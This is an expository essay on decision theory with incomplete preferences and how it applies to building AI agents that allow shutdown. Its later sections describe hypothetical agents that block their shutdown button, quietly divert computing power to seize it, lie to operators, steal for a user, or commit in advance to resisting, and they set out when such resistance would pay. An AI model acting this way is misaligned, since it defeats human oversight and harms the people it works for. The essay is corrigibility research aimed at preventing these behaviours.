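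Sophisticated choosers can't predict how they will choose between unranked options, so Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz in which the agent solves the tree once for each option she might pick at such a node, and then compares the solutions. With ordinary Strong Maximality, this procedure does not guarantee that she avoids a dominated outcome. Petersen attributes the failure to the fact that adding an option can change which others are acceptable, as when adding A rules out A− but not B. Backward induction compares options locally, so it can fail to rule out A− when A is not among the options being compared.

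If DSM replaces Strong Maximality, a sophisticated chooser always reaches an outcome that was acceptable at the start. Petersen shows that the chooser's choices also stay consistent over time under uncertainty, even if the probability of an event depends on what the chooser plans to do after it. He gives no separate proof for resolute choosers, since they never carry out a plan that was worse from an earlier standpoint.

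### Looking back while reasoning backwards

As Petersen says, condition (b) is a partial tie-breaker that never requires an agent to choose against her preferences. But how it breaks ties depends on the past. DSM would allow the musician to choose either A− or B if her problem began on the second day with only those two offers, but only B if she reached them after declining A. Decision-Tree Separability and Hammond's similar condition both forbid this difference.

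An agent who follows DSM can therefore use backward induction, as Petersen says, but she must still explain, as a resolute chooser must, why an expired offer matters. DSM is less restrictive than the Conservative Approach. Suppose she sets out to get A in the Precaution Money Pump. At node 3, the Conservative Approach requires her to refuse B, because she doesn't prefer it to A. Under DSM, she may change her mind and take B, but she may not refuse B and then accept B−.

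Thornley has remarked that agents with incomplete preferences have to be resolute to avoid money pumps, because sophisticated choosers escape the single-souring pump but follow dominated strategies in others. This is true of sophisticated choosers who respect separability, but Petersen's do not, so the remark doesn't conflict with Petersen's account. Thornley also thinks that the objections to resolute choice lose their force when the question is how an artificial agent will behave rather than what rationality requires. Petersen's theorems partly support this, because they show that an agent who follows DSM avoids loss, and they don't assume that departing from DSM would be irrational. Anyone who defends gaps as *rational* still has to answer Gustafsson.

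### Keeping what one has

Economists have a simpler way to handle gaps in preference. In work on uncertainty without precise probabilities, first circulated in 1986, Truman Bewley assumed *inertia*, meaning that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer. Michael Mandler has defended a similar habit, status quo maintenance, as rational for people with incomplete preferences, even though it can make their choices look inconsistent. If the musician holds A−, she refuses to swap it for B. If she holds B, she refuses to swap it for A. Yet she swaps A− for A. An observer who inferred a preference from every choice would think that her preferences ran in a circle. But she trades only for something she prefers, so no series of swaps can leave her with a worse version of what she had.

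But this habit can make her miss a gain. Suppose she holds A, and someone offers her B for it. If she accepts, she can then trade B for A+. She refuses the first trade because she doesn't prefer B to A, so she keeps A, although two trades would have given her A+. DSM rules out A from the start because A+ is available, so she must make the first trade. She may then keep B or trade it for A+.

She could also avoid the missed gain by applying inertia to whole plans, since she prefers the plan that ends in A+ to the plan of keeping A. But the rule would then no longer be about what she currently holds. On the second day of her original problem, the musician holds neither the plain law post nor the orchestra place, so inertia applies only if her *plan* to join the orchestra counts as the status quo. Inertia would then amount to the Conservative Approach.

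### Why might past choices matter?

Ruth Chang's work on commitment suggests an answer that doesn't rely on the expired offer. She argues that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for choosing one by putting her will behind it. If the musician has committed herself to music, she has such a reason to join the orchestra on the second day. Gustafsson could classify this as a change of preference, and he holds that if someone has to close a gap to avoid a money pump, the gap was irrational. On Chang's view, though, nothing was wrong with the gap before the musician committed. The larger limitation is that a musician who merely lets the deadline pass, without committing herself, has no new reason to reject A−.

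Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman appeal to projects that extend over time. Their central example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, a man wearing a device that delivers pain at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. At the highest settings, he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. Tenenbaum and Raffman treat his aim of living without much pain as a vague project, which enough turns together defeat although no single turn does. On their view, he can act irrationally over the whole period without making an irrational choice in any one week.

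Gustafsson replies that Quinn's example depends on cyclic preferences, since the man prefers each setting to the one before it and the first to the last. Gustafsson regards such preferences as irrational in themselves, so the example falls outside his principle about irrational sequences. But the musician's strict preferences aren't cyclic. We could also change Quinn's story so that the man has a preferential gap between neighbouring settings but still strictly prefers the first to the last. He could then turn the dial all the way up without choosing against a preference in any week.

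Against that version, Gustafsson would have to rely on his claim that a ban on a whole sequence can't guide anyone at a particular moment. But the man does have some guidance, since he knows he must stop somewhere. The musician has only two choices, so by the second day "somewhere" can only mean joining the orchestra. Gustafsson anticipates this move and replies that if she must join the orchestra on the second day, taking A− is itself an irrational step. His principle about sequences then still holds, and the musician's defender has to reject separability instead.

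## Would an AI agent with incomplete preferences come to act as if they were complete?

An engineer can build an agent with preferential gaps without first showing that gaps are rational. Thornley wants to build such agents to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is difficult because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying switched on.

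*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) gives a short proof that complete preferences make it hard to keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. Call a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown, a trajectory. Suppose the agent's job is to make money, so it prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to an equally long one that earns $1. It can't then be indifferent between a given shorter trajectory and both of the long ones. Since its preferences are complete, it must prefer the shorter trajectory to one of the long ones, or the reverse. It therefore has some preference about when it shuts down, which sometimes gives it a reason to interfere with the button. A fuller theorem that Thornley published the same year also assumes backward induction, the method sophisticated choosers use.

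Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have a preferential gap between every two trajectories of different lengths, while keeping their preferences among trajectories of the same length. These gaps must be wider than the musician's. An enormous bonus might make her prefer law, but the agent must not prefer a longer trajectory to a shorter one, however much the longer one is improved. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

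### Would a capable agent close its gaps?

Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, argued that capable agents will complete their preferences because incomplete preferences expose them to avoidable losses. Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments establish this only with added assumptions about how agents choose. An agent can keep its preferences incomplete and avoid the losses if it never chooses an option worse than one it has turned down.

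In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) offer a different argument, in which the agent gains by closing its gaps. They model an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In their example, John and David share a pizza, receive a few random offers to swap it for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one.

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
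|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
| David | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each agrees in advance to give up his veto, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

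David would lose from this deal if offers of pepperoni for anchovy were much more common than offers of anchovy for mushroom. So the contract has each man give up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with this kind of gap in its preferences has an incentive to complete them, by committing in advance or modifying itself.

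*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that it is odd for the model to have John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley built his reply on this point, noting in a comment that the argument considers only one way of choosing, a short-sighted form of inertia. He proposed another, the Caprice Rule, under which the agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all of its utility functions and better on at least one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that holds mushroom, and knows that it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni, will not stay with mushroom, so it needs no contract to get the benefit. If it can't foresee the second offer, it won't know that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no motive to change.

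Wentworth answered that an agent looking ahead may not know which offers will come. Thornley thinks the rule still works, because the agent can treat the first trade as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then trading for anchovy gives it pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. Whether or not the agent prefers that lottery to mushroom, it need not choose anything dominated.

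In the remaining case, a far-sighted designer or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that completing the agent's preferences can help here, but not always. Suppose the agent will face one of two equally likely situations. In one, choosing A means missing A+, and in the other, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated outcome is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. Thornley also concedes that ordinary training methods might make gaps in the agent's preferences hard to preserve, which is a question for experiments rather than decision theory.

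### Does avoiding losses wear the gaps away?

Once the musician has turned down the law post with its bonus, she can avoid a loss only by reliably choosing the orchestra over the law post without the bonus, as if she preferred the orchestra. Trammelling is the worry that enough choices like this would lead an agent to act as if its preferences were complete.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* addresses this question in terms of trammelling, which Petersen takes to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of options an agent may choose. He argues that trammelling doesn't happen if the agent knows the whole decision tree, or at least the probabilities of its branches. An agent following DSM, his rule against plans that were dominated earlier, picks a complete plan at the start, and several plans may be acceptable. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a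 bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to either one.

This changes when the decision tree has branches that the agent never considered. Suppose the musician declines the law post with its bonus, believing that she will then join the orchestra, and the firm unexpectedly offers her the same post without the bonus. She must refuse it to avoid ending up with less than she knowingly gave up, so the new option forces a choice that her preferences left open.

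Petersen proves a limit on how far an agent can come to act as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two in different classes. However the decision tree grows, the agent's choice remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. Roughly, these are the best options in each class. In Thornley's proposal, each trajectory length would be a class, provided the agent can rank all trajectories of that length. The agent might come to act as if it preferred a good short trajectory to a poor long one, but not as if it preferred the best short one to the best long one.

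The proof requires transitive preferences and comparability, and a tree without chance events. Petersen also says that his case for known trees is conceptual rather than formal. Thornley was more pessimistic in 2024, writing that agents who avoid dominated options would eventually behave as if their preferences were complete if they faced a wide enough variety of choices. Petersen's limit suggests that Thornley's claim is too strong, at least in the cases the limit covers.

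Wentworth objected that Petersen had removed the problem only by definition. If an agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, the trammelling has all happened at once. Safety depends on what the agent does, not on which other plans it might have picked. Wentworth gave the example of an agent that must choose between a plan in which someone presses the button and a plan in which nobody does. It might pick the second and then actively stop its operators from pressing the button.

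Petersen replied that one choice reveals little about preferences. Given a choice of A, A+ and B, the musician may pick B today and A+ tomorrow. This is a good answer to the claim that her preferences were secretly complete, but it doesn't help operators who can't reach the button. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down. He said it matters because it shows that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability from one trajectory length to another, and Thornley's proposal adds further principles to determine what the agent does. The two men came close to agreeing on the test. A safe agent should refuse to spend resources on influencing whether the button is pressed, but should spend them on doing better in either case. Anyone who inferred the agent's preferences from that behaviour would find a gap in them.

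### Leaving the button alone

The most important of those further principles is Timestep Dominance, which requires the agent to prefer lottery X to lottery Y if X *timestep-dominates* Y. This means that X has at least as high an expected total utility as Y given shutdown at each possible time, and a higher one given shutdown at some possible time.

In Thornley's example, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone or block it. Leaving it alone gives the agent utility 1 at the first step, and blocking it gives 0 because blocking uses resources. If the agent is still running at the second step, it gains another 2.

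| Action | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected total would block the button. But leaving the button alone gives a higher total whether shutdown comes early (1 rather than 0) or late (3 rather than 2). Blocking has the higher expected total only because it makes late shutdown more likely, and an agent with preferential gaps between runs of different lengths has no reason to accept a lower total at each length for that.

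Thornley argued in an online discussion that trammelling could not undo this, because it turns gaps into preferences and does not reverse preferences the agent already has. To make blocking attractive, trammelling would have to create a preference for a long run worth 2 over a short run worth 1. The agent would first have to face a plain choice between those two runs, certain that leaving the button alone meant early shutdown, and later give late shutdown some probability. An agent that updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability from zero, so Thornley expects that competent agents won't go through this sequence. He added that he wasn't yet confident of the argument. It fits poorly with his training method, which gives agents plain choices of this kind, though before they are competent.

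The argument also depends on the agent losing something by resisting, and a participant in the same discussion doubted that it always does. An agent working on a long-term plan can divert some computing power to seizing the button today and lose nothing if it is shut down tomorrow, because the plan would not have produced anything by then. An agent may also have idle moments, and lying to its operators may take less effort than collecting true data. In such cases leaving the button alone need not dominate, and Timestep Dominance gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

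Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that resisting shutdown almost always uses up something the agent could have put toward its goals. Designers can add to this disadvantage, for instance by training in an aversion to resisting, and even a weak aversion would help. He grants an exception when surviving an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful, because the agent may then expect a value of 10 rather than 2 from the longer run. Resisting is then better given late shutdown and worse given early shutdown, so neither option dominates. Thornley expects the agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the chance of a longer run rises only from 0.1 to 0.1001, but he chose those figures to illustrate the point.

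### Complete where it counts

The 2025 paper derives Timestep Dominance, now called Neutrality, instead of adding it as a separate principle:

1. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. (Thornley abbreviates this condition to POST.)
2. Given three further conditions, such as never preferring in a circle, it has preferences between two lotteries only if they give some probability to exactly the same lengths.
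3. An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who would happily take any flavour of ice cream on a prize wheel won't bribe the shop to bias the spin.
4. From steps 2 and 3, it follows that the agent won't pay to shift probability between trajectory lengths.
5. If it also follows maximality, it never resists shutdown when resisting is costly.

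With more assumptions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+. Let uᵢ(X) be the expected utility of lottery X given a trajectory of length i. The agent chooses X over Y whenever the sum of uᵢ(X) over all possible lengths exceeds the sum of uᵢ(Y). These sums are not weighted by the probabilities of the lengths. If both lengths count equally in the button example, leaving the button alone scores 1 + 3 = 4 and blocking it scores 0 + 2 = 2.

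Thornley also argues that a competent agent will never be completely certain that it can't be shut down at a given time. Its real choices will therefore always be between lotteries that cover the same possible shutdown times, and Thornley says its preferences over these lotteries are complete. So the agent acts on complete preferences once deployed, as the proposal intends. This is meant to be harmless because the completed ranking ignores how likely the agent is to be shut down early. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when the agent learns from them to ignore that likelihood.

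The paper proves nothing about sequences of choices. It relies on designers being able to train agents to choose resolutely, so that money pumps give the agents no reason to fill the gaps in their preferences.

That reliance causes a difficulty elsewhere, because neutral agents violate independence. Thornley's example uses three lotteries:

- X, from allowing shutdown: a total of 1 given early shutdown (probability 0.8) and 6 given late shutdown (0.2).
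- Y, from resisting: 1 given early shutdown (0.2) and 5 given late shutdown (0.8).
- Z: late shutdown for certain, with a total of 1.

The agent prefers X (allowing shutdown) to Y (resisting it). Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets to choose between X and Y (heads) or receives Z (tails). Its expected total given late shutdown is about 1.8 if it plans to choose X and about 2.8 if it plans to choose Y, because under the second plan a late shutdown is more likely to have followed heads, the good branch. The expected total given early shutdown is the same under both plans. So the agent prefers the plan of choosing Y before the toss, but prefers X after the coin lands heads.

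Thornley argues that an agent can exploit such a reversal only if it can bind itself in advance, for example by building a robot to resist on its behalf, which would probably take a lot of resources and be easy to notice. But a fully resolute agent doesn't need a robot, because it can plan to resist after heads and then stick to the plan. The limited resoluteness of DSM looks safer, since under that rule a plan decides only between options where the agent has no strict preference, and after heads the agent strictly prefers to allow shutdown. Yet this limit also leaves the agent open to money pumps that exploit violations of independence. Petersen's theorems don't show how such an agent would fare. When he discussed the matter with Wentworth, he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both DSM and Thornley's principles.

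### Training, and what it costs

Thornley proposes creating the gaps with one change to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent plays the same environment several times, perhaps ten, and can make each run longer or shorter. The designers multiply its usual reward by λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and n is how many times it has already chosen that length in the series. Repeating a length therefore earns less. They erase its memory between runs, so it can't alternate lengths and does best by choosing one at random. Within each length, it still earns most by doing its task well. A second stage lowers the reward for timestep-dominated choices, such as spending ten seconds to make early shutdown less likely.

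An agent that chooses randomly might still spend resources to get a longer run. In many current systems, a deterministic network produces a set of probabilities, and the randomness enters only at the last step. Thornley expects agents that choose randomly to avoid such spending too, because training generally penalizes spending resources for no benefit. For example, an agent that is equally happy to fetch either of two identical cups of coffee earns less reward if it bribes the barista to hand over the left one.

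Thornley reports that the method worked well when he and four co-authors tried it on simple reinforcement-learning agents. The method trains agents to choose randomly between run lengths and checks whether they do. That is different from avoiding exploitation by a money pump, which requires an agent to remember what it has turned down and use that to guide its next choice. The method doesn't teach this, because it rewards agents for varying the length of separate runs and erases their memory in between.

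Even if training succeeds, ignoring the chance of shutdown can make an agent perform badly. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that people shut it down early is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Working therefore earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns a dollar more than working whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals.

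Thornley thinks an agent that allows shutdown has to be reckless in this way. If we replace "work" with "disable the button" and "steal" with "carry on with the task", the numbers can stay the same. An agent that looks only at payoffs and shutdown times must then treat the two cases alike, so if it refuses to steal, it will also disable the button. He proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to care about not stealing, which changes the payoffs so that the agent can treat the two cases differently. This works only for faults that people notice, and only after the agent has committed them.
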